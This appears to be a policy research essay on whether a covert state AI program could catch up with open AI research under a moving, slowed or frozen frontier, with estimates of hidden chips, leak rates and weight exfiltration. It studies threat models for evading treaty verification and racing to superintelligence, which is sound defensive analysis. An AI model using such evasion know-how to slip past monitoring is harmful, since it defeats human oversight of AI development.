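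DeepSeek's own research would have been worth far less without the other 12. This is strong evidence against the claim, in the second half of step 3, that borrowed work stops helping once a program starts original research.

Open research also saves compute and time on private experiments. Khatri and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to develop a recipe and then published it, so a covert program could start its own tests from that recipe. Wen and colleagues found that those optimizers lose much of their advantage in larger models, which saves other researchers months of testing. Public training code and text collections give the program a baseline. Any reliable improvement on the best public recipe is a private advance, whereas a program that started from the methods of 2019 would first have to rediscover six years of progress.

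Several small discoveries may not add up to a large one, because their gains can overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, training became 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Patel and Han's results show a similar overlap. Better data and better models together gave about 1.57-fold progress a year, or a factor of 15 over six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. If a covert program found five improvements that each made training 1.3 times more efficient, and they overlapped as much as those Gundlach and colleagues combined, the total gain would be about 2.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold.

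A few such discoveries could be enough for a program with as many chips as the best open developer. It needs a 1.3-fold private advance if open efficiency triples each year, or a 1.8-fold advance if open efficiency grows tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. A program with a tenth of the chips needs at least a 13-fold advance. That is nearly as much as the 15-fold gain that Patel and Han measured for six years of public progress in data and model design. However, their small experiments probably missed some of the gains available at larger scale.

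The first half of step 3 is therefore a serious obstacle for a small program. The second half is wrong, because open research keeps making the program's own work cheaper and more productive after the program has caught up. A small program would most likely fall short because it had too few chips to test its ideas properly and train a large model with the ones that worked.

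## Can downloaded AI models do the research that no one has published?

The calculations so far assumed that people do a covert program's original research. If AI models can do it, the program can use downloaded models for this work as well as borrowing published methods. A downloaded model can go beyond what papers already report by proposing new ideas, writing the code to test them and interpreting the results, and nobody outside the program learns what it finds. Step 3 of the parity argument separates borrowed work from original research, but a downloaded model that does research is both borrowed and a source of original research.

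Step 1 is true only if we define the program's own research to include whatever the model discovers. By that definition, a government with very few AI scientists could still do research of its own.

Downloaded AI models also suit a secret program. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. They can't defect or leave for a better job, and their operators can log everything they do and erase their memory afterwards. Using them would ease the shortage of experienced staff, which is one of the main difficulties for a small secret team.

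### How much AI research AI does now

The best evidence comes from closed companies, and a covert program cannot download their strongest models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, and gives the company's own figures. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

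IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much the AI contributed. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously. Because Claude both investigated and graded the work, the rise in the share it led, from under 1% to 26%, is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

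Even if AI does a large share of the work, progress may not be faster. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks looking for a speed-up at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that, tentatively, 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI assistance. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

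Some observers think AI assistance is the wrong explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running discussion thread, a commenter on METR's findings pointed out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

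OpenAI's data show a sharper break in the trend. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's models after pretraining. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell on a logarithmic scale by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

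That comparison starts from an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, confirms that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. We can't tell from the data whether that is right, so the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AI researchers caused the improvement.

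AI probably sped up research at the leading companies in 2026, though perhaps by well under a factor of two. Its work now includes choosing what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Fist and colleagues report that in another project, on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in about a week, while two human researchers achieved 23%.

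### Discoveries that were not in the literature

Results from autumn 2026 show that AI models can do more than rearrange what they have read, so a secret program using a borrowed model need not stay level with open research for ever. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. Harvey (2026), in a note on the multiplication algorithm, says mathematicians had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. Because of that belief, no published paper contained the faster method.

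The second case is closer to what a covert program would want. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they are withholding the methods (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). So AI models have already produced a private advance of the kind that IBM kept secret for more than a decade.

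The two companies made their discoveries separately, though, while testing unreleased models. If several developers have models of similar ability, they may find the same things at about the same time, and a private advance would not last as long. A program using a public model would be especially vulnerable, because anyone else can ask the same model the same questions.

Mathematics also suits AI better than most AI research does. A computer can check a proof quickly, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep whichever works. Testing a new training method may take weeks on many chips. Fist and colleagues warn that gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to other work. A downloaded model running on few chips would have its best chance with ideas that take little computation to test, like a quarter of the innovations Barnett studied.

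### What an open-weight model can contribute

The best model a covert program can download probably trails the best closed models by six to ten months. If the lag is the same for research tasks, the open-weight models of December 2026 resemble the closed models of February to June 2026. In February, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development, and in April its choices of next step were at least as good as the researchers' 64% of the time. A covert program in December would therefore have a model that is very capable at engineering but still needs people to direct most of the research. The program might get the equivalent of Anthropic's August 2026 AI workforce between February and June 2027.

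This is a rough way to estimate research ability. Anthropic's staff may have needed time to learn how to delegate, in which case the models of early 2026 could already have led more work than they did. But Anthropic uses unreleased models internally, which would make the open models' lag longer.

Tests of engineering tasks can also overstate a model's ability. A study in *Notes*, METR's collection of short research posts, looked at AI-written changes to real software projects and found that about half of those that passed the automated tests would not have been good enough for the projects' maintainers. In another post, Thomas Kwa considers Anthropic's finding that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents make each researcher at least twice as productive, which is a large effect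 but much less than eightfold.

An outside researcher can also measure AI's contribution through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100s, so the contest resembles a very small covert laboratory. But its record of successful improvements is hard to interpret because some of an AI agent's ideas may come from papers in its training data, failed ideas never appear, and a method that wins at this size may be useless in a large model.

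By a rough estimate, a secret program could run 10,000 copies of DeepSeek-R1 on 500 H100 chips. That is twice the estimated number of technical staff at the leading AI companies. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, and each weight requires about two operations, so a token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. An H100 performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second could in theory produce 5,400 tokens a second. If memory limits reduce this to 1,000, and each copy generates 50 tokens a second, one chip can run 20 copies.

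Ten thousand copies of a model would contribute less than ten thousand scientists. The copies share training and blind spots, so many of them will produce the same idea. They also all need to run experiments, and the program has few chips left for those.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Taxis and drivers are at one extreme, with an elasticity of zero, because a firm with ten of each gains nothing from an eleventh driver. Handwritten and typed copies of a letter are at the other extreme, because either can replace the other. AI research lies somewhere between, since a better researcher can learn more from each experiment but sometimes still needs to run one.

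A common formula for the speed of research, R, combines labour L and compute for experiments E:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When it equals one, the formula becomes R = √(L × E), a special case economists call Cobb–Douglas. The table starts with one unit of each input and increases only labour. The last column instead shows how many times a rival's labour the program would need to keep up if the rival had one unit of each input and the program had only a tenth of a unit of compute.

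| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Maximum speed | Labour needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 | 410 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit | 2.8 times |

A small change in the elasticity makes a large difference to a program with little compute. If the elasticity is one, a program with a tenth of the compute can make up for it with ten times the labour. At 0.8 it needs about 410 times the labour, and at 0.5 no amount of labour is enough.

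Nobody has measured the elasticity well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the staff and research compute of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When they used each company's total research compute, the elasticity was well above one, so labour could readily replace compute. When they allowed for the growing size of the best models, which means frontier-sized experiments need ever more compute, it was close to zero. These two estimates, from the same companies and years, put a covert program at opposite ends of the table.

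In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2025) argues that a shortage of compute would hold up AI researchers only at a late stage. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop failures early. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. But some important methods show their value only in large models, and even better researchers can't make a small run behave like a large one. Scher mentions both papers and concludes that the importance of this bottleneck is not publicly established.

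The speed-up at Anthropic might help to settle the dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses it to estimate how much research labour must have increased. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the pace of overall progress through software alone means improving algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity is one, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. It may need to increase about 10 times by now, because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the increase at about 12 times.

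An elasticity of 0.5 is too low if this account is right and Anthropic did not also run more experiments, because at that value research could never go more than twice as fast. But Anthropic probably did run more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is included. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but research experiments use chips separately from training runs.

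Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume, in their main forecast, that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to that of experimental compute, so a covert program's progress would slow towards zero if its stock of hidden chips were fixed. They made this assumption partly for simplicity. In an appendix they add labour, and progress can then continue as long as labour grows. A free-rider's labour would grow whenever somebody released a better model.

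The elasticity is probably high for mathematical shortcuts and more efficient code, and low for new network designs that must be tested in large runs. A covert program could favour the first kind of research, but would then have fewer ideas to choose from.

### When everyone has the same assistants

Even if downloaded models do research well, open developers can run the same models on more chips. The illustration below applies Tadepalli's formula to a covert program whose rivals have 25 times as many human researchers and ten times as many chips.

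| Who does the research | Covert program's speed relative to its rivals |
|---|---|
| People only | 6% |
| The same AI models on both sides | 10% |
| AI models, with the rivals' twice as productive | 7% |

In the second and third rows, AI does nearly all the research, and each side's AI labour grows in proportion to its chips. The program gains on its rivals because its small staff no longer holds it back, but its disadvantage in chips now limits its labour as well as its experiments. If the rivals' models are better, most of the gain disappears.

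The program would still move much faster than before. If it gave half its chips to AI workers and got ten times as much labour, the formula implies that its research would go about 2.6 times as fast, even with half as many experiments. A program a few years from some dangerous capability might reach it much sooner, though its rivals would probably reach it first.

Under the earlier assumptions, a program with a tenth of the open field's compute would do research at 10% of the field's speed, and to get a lead it would need its discoveries to stay private for about 23 years. This may be too pessimistic, because large groups duplicate each other's work, so a tenth of the inputs could yield more than a tenth of the discoveries. If discoveries grew only with the square root of the inputs, the program would work at 32% of the field's speed and would need to keep its discoveries private for more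 than seven years. Even seven years looks unlikely in a field where two companies can independently find the same cryptographic weaknesses.

Closed companies have an even larger advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that they run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. A state program would have far more compute than a member of the public, but it would still achieve less than a company with identical models if the company could run more of them for longer.

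This reply assumes that rivals use their advantage. Under Tadepalli's formula, a program with a tenth of a rival's compute could match the rival's speed if it had about 6.6 times as much labour. It could never have that much more labour than a rival running the same models on ten times as many chips, but it might if the rival had stopped using AI for this research. The program might also pursue a line of work that others had dismissed, where it would have few real competitors.

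A feedback loop could change the picture further. Better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. If AI labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency A while the number of chips stays fixed, the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Here α is the importance of labour relative to experiments, λ measures how much more research effort increases progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates without any new chips if αλ is greater than β, because each improvement speeds up the next, and slows down if αλ is smaller. The formula assumes an elasticity of one, and a lower elasticity would make the loop harder to sustain.

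A secret program could in principle start such a loop with a downloaded model and a few thousand chips. Its rivals could do the same, and those with better models could start earlier. With ten times the chips, they would also accelerate sooner, so the loop would tend to widen their lead. The secret program could get ahead only if its rivals held back or if it found one of the necessary ideas before they did.

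## How would an agreement to slow or halt AI change the outcome?

An agreement to restrict AI would make a covert program's rivals hold back, so a small program might overtake them. But the agreement would also cut off some of the research that the program uses. Which effect is larger depends on how much the agreement slows open research.

### A frontier that moves, slows or stops

Suppose that governments freeze AI development completely. They cap the size of training runs and ban research into better methods. The largest permitted run uses ten times as much compute as a covert program can put into its own. The program knows every method published before the freeze, and its own research doubles its efficiency every two years. After t years its effective compute has grown by a factor of 2^(t/2), so it draws level when:

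2^(t/2) = 10, which gives t = 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 years

From then on the program leads, and its lead grows every year because nobody else is improving. It doubles every two years, which is an improvement of only 41% a year, far slower than the yearly tripling assumed for open research in the earlier examples.

The table applies the lead condition from those examples to a moving and a slowed frontier. It assumes that the program absorbs 67% of open progress after three months and that each side's compute stays fixed.

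| Open frontier | Time to reach the frontier as it stood at the start | Time to draw level with the current frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Moving (efficiency triples every year) | 2.3 years | Never |
| Slowed (efficiency grows 20% a year) | 5.0 years | 8.1 years |
| Frozen | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |

If open developers keep advancing, the program absorbs enough of their work to pass their starting level in 2.3 years, but they are far ahead by then. The program misses a third of their progress, which is slightly more than its own research adds, so it falls further behind by about 1.6% a year. If it absorbed all their progress, it would catch up after 7.4 years. But open developers would also be buying more chips, and if their largest training runs grow by more than 41% a year, the program never catches up, even with full absorption.

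Which case is worst therefore depends on the danger. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, the secret program reaches that level soonest when open research keeps advancing, although open developers reach it first. If the danger is that one state has much better AI than everyone else, a state that patiently violates the agreement has its best chance of gaining that lead when open research is frozen.

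A research ban would also protect a cheater's discoveries. Everyone who complies would stop looking for the same methods, so the cheater could be the only one to have them until the agreement ends or somebody leaks them.

The two-year doubling is an assumption, because nobody has measured how fast a hidden program would improve. It falls within a range that a participant suggested in a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A. The participant imagined that under a complete halt, a covert project with 100,000 AI chips would make its algorithms 10 to 100 times better between 2030 and 2040, which means doubling about every one and a half to three years.

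Hidden chips may not last that long. Another participant thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would hurt a program that can't get new ones. If half of the program's chips failed every five years, it would take 11 years instead of 6.6 to catch up with the frozen frontier, even if its research didn't slow down.

### Slowing down by adding chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes slower frontier AI development in detail. It is a recommendation written as a story, not a prediction. In the story, actions by the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

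According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training better models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on safety before going any further.

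Under the forecasters' Plan A, almost all AI research would be public as it happens, including code, algorithms and experiments, but the models' weights would stay locked inside the data centres. Free-riders now often get a model without its training recipe. Plan A would give them the recipe, but they would need their own chips to train a model with it.

The forecasters considered two arrangements that are more secretive than full transparency. In one, researchers work inside a guarded site that releases only edited reports, but they go home and take ideas with them. In the other, researchers and inspectors have to stay on site and can't communicate with the outside. The forecasters guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% with edited reports and 14% with sealed sites. They would like security experts to make better estimates.

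The table applies the guesses to a covert program over ten years. Each figure is the efficiency gain the program would get from leaked research alone, ignoring the absorption delay.

| Arrangement | Share leaked (guess) | Gain if open efficiency triples every year | Gain if it grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fully public | 67% | 1,600-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Edited reports only | 47% | 175-fold | 2.4-fold |
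| Sealed sites | 14% | 4.7-fold | 1.3-fold |

On these guesses, slowing algorithmic progress protects better against a covert program than keeping that progress secret. The program would gain less if research were fully public but improved algorithmic efficiency by 20% a year than if research were sealed but tripled efficiency every year. Secrecy still matters a great deal if progress stays fast.

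This is close to the forecasters' own reasoning. They think algorithms are extremely difficult to keep secret, so they would rather have fewer new ones. The AI Futures Project says that limiting leaks is one of the main reasons Plan A improves AI mostly by adding compute. A covert program benefits from a better algorithm when it leaks, but not from another million chips in an inspected data centre. The plan also steers companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training environments, software designed for particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale.

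The forecasters also expected publication to weaken the motive for finding new algorithms, since a company couldn't keep a discovery to itself. This now looks doubtful. A podcast host told Romeo, who co-wrote the plan, that scientists like to publish and that freedom to do so might attract more of them to the work. According to a comment in the discussion, Romeo found this compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation rather than transparency.

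The plan also depends on preventing leaks of model weights, which the forecasters warn would greatly accelerate covert projects. They suggest limiting the data that leaves a research site to about one megabyte a second and copying all of it to a public database. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, could be smuggled out over the network in about 12 days. Astral Codex Ten says this would take decades, but that would be true only if models became hundreds of times larger. For a model of today's size, the protection would come mainly from inspectors noticing the transfer.

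### How many chips could stay hidden?

Plan A's forecasters estimated that China could divert and keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assumed a well-run Chinese effort, beginning a year before the agreement, and a competent American search. Astral Codex Ten's figure for hidden chips, 1.5%, is just above this range.

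One branch of the story follows such a program, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project. The program's share is 0.25% of the total, towards the low end of the range. Roughly half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the covert program has about 0.5% as much research compute as the open field.

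One reader asked why, in this branch, a covert program would need more than ten years to do a year's work. The agreement seems to begin about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and most new algorithms are public, yet the reader inferred that the covert program would not match top human experts until about 2043 or reach superintelligence until 2044. The project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert program would have far less of it.

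The strength of that reply depends on how steeply research slows when compute is short. The table shows how long a covert program would take to do one year of the open field's research. One column assumes research speed is proportional to compute. The other uses Tadepalli's formula, in which speed depends on compute^0.45, and gives both sides the same amount of research labour.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Speed proportional to compute | Tadepalli's formula, equal labour |
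|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 years | 16 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 years | 11 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 years | 5 years |

The forecasters' estimate of more than a decade is plausible for the program in the story. It is less secure at the top of their own range, where the more favourable formula gives five years. Leaked research would shorten all these times, and a shortage of staff or of chips to run AI researchers on would lengthen them. The estimate comes from a model with several guessed inputs, so it would not be surprising if the true time were half or twice as long.

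The risk from covert projects also depends on when the agreement starts. One of the authors says these projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had taken over most AI research, because a cheater would start with better methods and better AI researchers. An agreement that started earlier than the one in the story would be safer.

### What smuggling suggests

Data on chip smuggling provide a partial check on the estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of these, so investigators may have traced fewer than half.

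For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million for the leading chip designers' total output. If that total is taken as the world's supply, the median estimate for smuggled chips would be about 3.3% of it, which is more than twice the top of Plan A's range and larger than the covert program's whole stock in the story.

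The two estimates measure different things, however. A smuggled chip has escaped American export controls, but it may be in an ordinary commercial data centre that Chinese officials know about and inspectors could find. Plan A's range covers only chips that would stay hidden after a search designed to find them. The world would also have many more chips by 2029, so smuggled chips from 2025 would be a smaller share of the total, and many might be worn out.

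The smuggling figures still give a reason for caution. Sellers and buyers moved hundreds of thousands of chips while the American government was trying to stop them, and outsiders can estimate the total only to within a factor of about five. A government preparing to cheat would have better resources than most smugglers.

Chips that escape the first search may still be found later. A reader cited a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the covert program, and one of the authors replied that this figure did not yet account for detection. The AI Futures Project says that a project with 500,000 would very likely be found. Its forecasters are more confident that AI will produce reliable lie detectors and better ways to check what chips are doing, so that by 2040 both governments can be nearly certain that no covert project exists. One of the authors sees about a two-thirds chance that lie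 detectors like those in the story will arrive before superintelligence.

### Forbidden methods and idle chips

One reader of Plan A asked what would prevent a secret project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed to ban, and this is a serious gap in the plan. For example, Plan A would have companies avoid training models to reason in strings of numbers that people can't read, because inspectors now learn a lot from models' written reasoning. If such models turned out to be more capable, only a covert program would benefit, and it could also build on the public research.

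The damage depends on how much compute the forbidden methods need, since a program with 500,000 chips would gain little from a method that helps only in huge training runs. In the discussion, a participant defended Plan A by saying that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues similarly attribute 88% to two scale-dependent innovations, but they measured past progress in pretraining. Their result doesn't rule out a new method that works well on small systems.

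One critic thought open researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research. Another pointed out that by one estimate a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do at full speed. If a program with 1.5 million H100-equivalents knew how to use them as efficiently as a brain, it would have enough hardware for more than a million brains, and its shortage of chips would do little to protect anyone.

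One of the authors replied that this is a reason to limit algorithmic progress and let compute grow, since algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't. That addresses leaks, but it doesn't help if the covert program makes the breakthrough itself. The AI Futures Project is open to tighter limits on research if governments are willing, but fears that restricting what researchers may say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

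A participant also noted that sharing research only between governments would create a different problem. If American and Chinese officials both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret. Keeping the algorithm from the public would not prevent this, and these two states are the best able to hide chips.

Davidson objects that Plan A, by adding chips while holding back algorithms, accumulates a huge amount of compute that developers may not use for the most dangerous research but could quickly redirect to it if the agreement collapsed. A covert program would make this risk worse. Suppose a state had 20 million chips in inspected data centres, a tenth of the world's total, and 500,000 hidden elsewhere. On leaving the agreement, it could run its secret methods on about 40 times as many chips as before. A program that had found a better method but lacked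 the compute to exploit it could then gain a large lead almost at once.

One Plan A author accepts that a version of the plan could meet Davidson's objection by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and that this would be easier to enforce. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion guessed that such a version might by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. But it would help a covert program, because open algorithms would keep improving and leaking, and open developers would have fewer chips to stay ahead with. The choice between the versions depends on whether governments should worry more about the agreement collapsing or about someone cheating while it lasts. Plan A ranks collapse as the greater risk, which makes its preference for more chips harder to defend.

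### Halting both chips and research

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would come much closer to freezing the frontier. Besides capping training runs at 10^24 FLOP, it would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. It would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training a model across many scattered computers.

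Scher argues that neither the limits on chips nor the limits on research would be enough alone, because gains in compute, algorithms or data can each make up for restrictions on the others.

Limits on chips alone would quickly lose their effect if published research kept tripling efficiency every year. In less than four years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP speculatively estimated for GPT-5. The 16 unmonitored chips, which could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, would reach the same level in a little over five years. These figures are too pessimistic if many improvements work only in larger runs, but a fixed limit would still become less effective each year.

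Limits on research alone would not stop a developer with more chips from getting ahead. Everyone would still have the methods published before the ban, and a developer with ten times the chips could use those methods to train a model with ten times the effective compute. Such limits would also be hard to enforce, because many of the experiments that Barnett studied were small, and experiments of that size could escape detection.

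Scher nevertheless expects a ban to discourage most researchers and investors, and informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, but it is useful for testing the frozen-frontier example. Suppose that efficiency tripled every year before the ban, and that progress slows as effort falls in one of two ways.

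| Research effort remaining (guess) | Time for a tenfold gain if progress is proportional to effort | Time if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 years | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 210 years | 21 years |

The shortest time happens to equal the one in the example. It is probably too short for a real covert program, because it is based on everyone who breaks the ban working as one team and sharing results. Lawbreakers who couldn't safely publish or meet would repeat each other's work. A large state program might still do much of the remaining research and could use AI models as researchers, so the research ban would slow it but not stop it.

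The example also assumes that the hidden program's training run is a tenth of the permitted size, which suits a small group better than a state. Under this draft, sixteen H100s could finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in about six months. A state that had hidden 500,000 H100-equivalents, and could connect them, would pass the 10^24 ceiling in less than an hour and a half and could repeat a run of GPT-5's estimated size in four days. It would be ahead of every law-abiding developer's new models from the start, instead of needing 6.6 years to draw level, and would only have to get from the best existing models to something dangerous.

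Finding such a program would therefore matter more under a halt than under Plan A. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, eight of which target covert projects. These include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, sting operations and inspections at short notice. An American scheme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows short-notice inspections that a country can't refuse, but no country has ever asked for one. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programs, because its only conspicuous inputs are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few of them.

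A halt must also cover everyone who could take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Those developers could then openly overtake the ones that had stopped.

### How much a hidden lead would be worth

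The same number of hidden chips could matter more under a halt than under Plan A. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, the participant who imagined a state hiding 100,000 chips thought they would give it little strategic advantage while the world kept adding inspected data centres. Under a halt, a secret program with those chips might by 2040 be a few years from fully automating AI research, and could reach superintelligence a few years after that.

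Another participant wanted to go further than a halt and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines used in those factories. Rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again might then take 10 to 20 years, and a covert program would have nowhere to buy replacements for broken chips. The same person put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it. These are one commenter's guesses, but the argument about replacements does not depend on them.

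This participant also argued that a secret lead would be worth less in a world without much AI. Under Plan A, a state with a better hidden model could try to take control of enormous data centres, millions of robots and automated weapons that already existed. After a long halt, it would first have to build them, and other countries would probably notice. Someone replied that each government can gain power by secretly developing better AI than the agreement allows, however dangerous it believes AI to be. If both governments fear AI more, they will set a lower limit, but each will still be tempted to exceed it.

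## Are open models already good enough for cyberattacks and biological weapons?

Some dangerous uses of AI require a fixed level of capability, however good other people's models are. To break into one company's computers, for example, a state only has to get past that company's defences. It doesn't have to keep up with its rivals' AI, as it would if its goal were to have better AI than they do.

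A program with such an aim avoids most of the obstacles in the earlier calculations. Once a closed model can do some dangerous task, an open-weight model will probably be able to do it some months later. Anyone who downloads that model then has the same ability without doing any research, and a few hidden chips would be enough to run it.

Whether a model is good enough for an attack depends on who is using it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes possible attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A novice may need the model's help with almost everything, while a state weapons laboratory may need it for one difficult step. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better someone performs a task with an AI model than with other available means. Even a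 model with extensive knowledge provides little uplift if its user could have found the same information with a search engine.

The level of AI needed for a cyberattack can also rise, because companies fix their software and an attack that works this year may fail next year. Growing a particular virus will be about as hard next year as it is now, however good other people's AI becomes. But vaccines and checks on DNA orders can still reduce the danger.

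### How well open models hack in tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares closed models with two strong open-weight ones: GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. For most of 2025, AISI had found that open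 models lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

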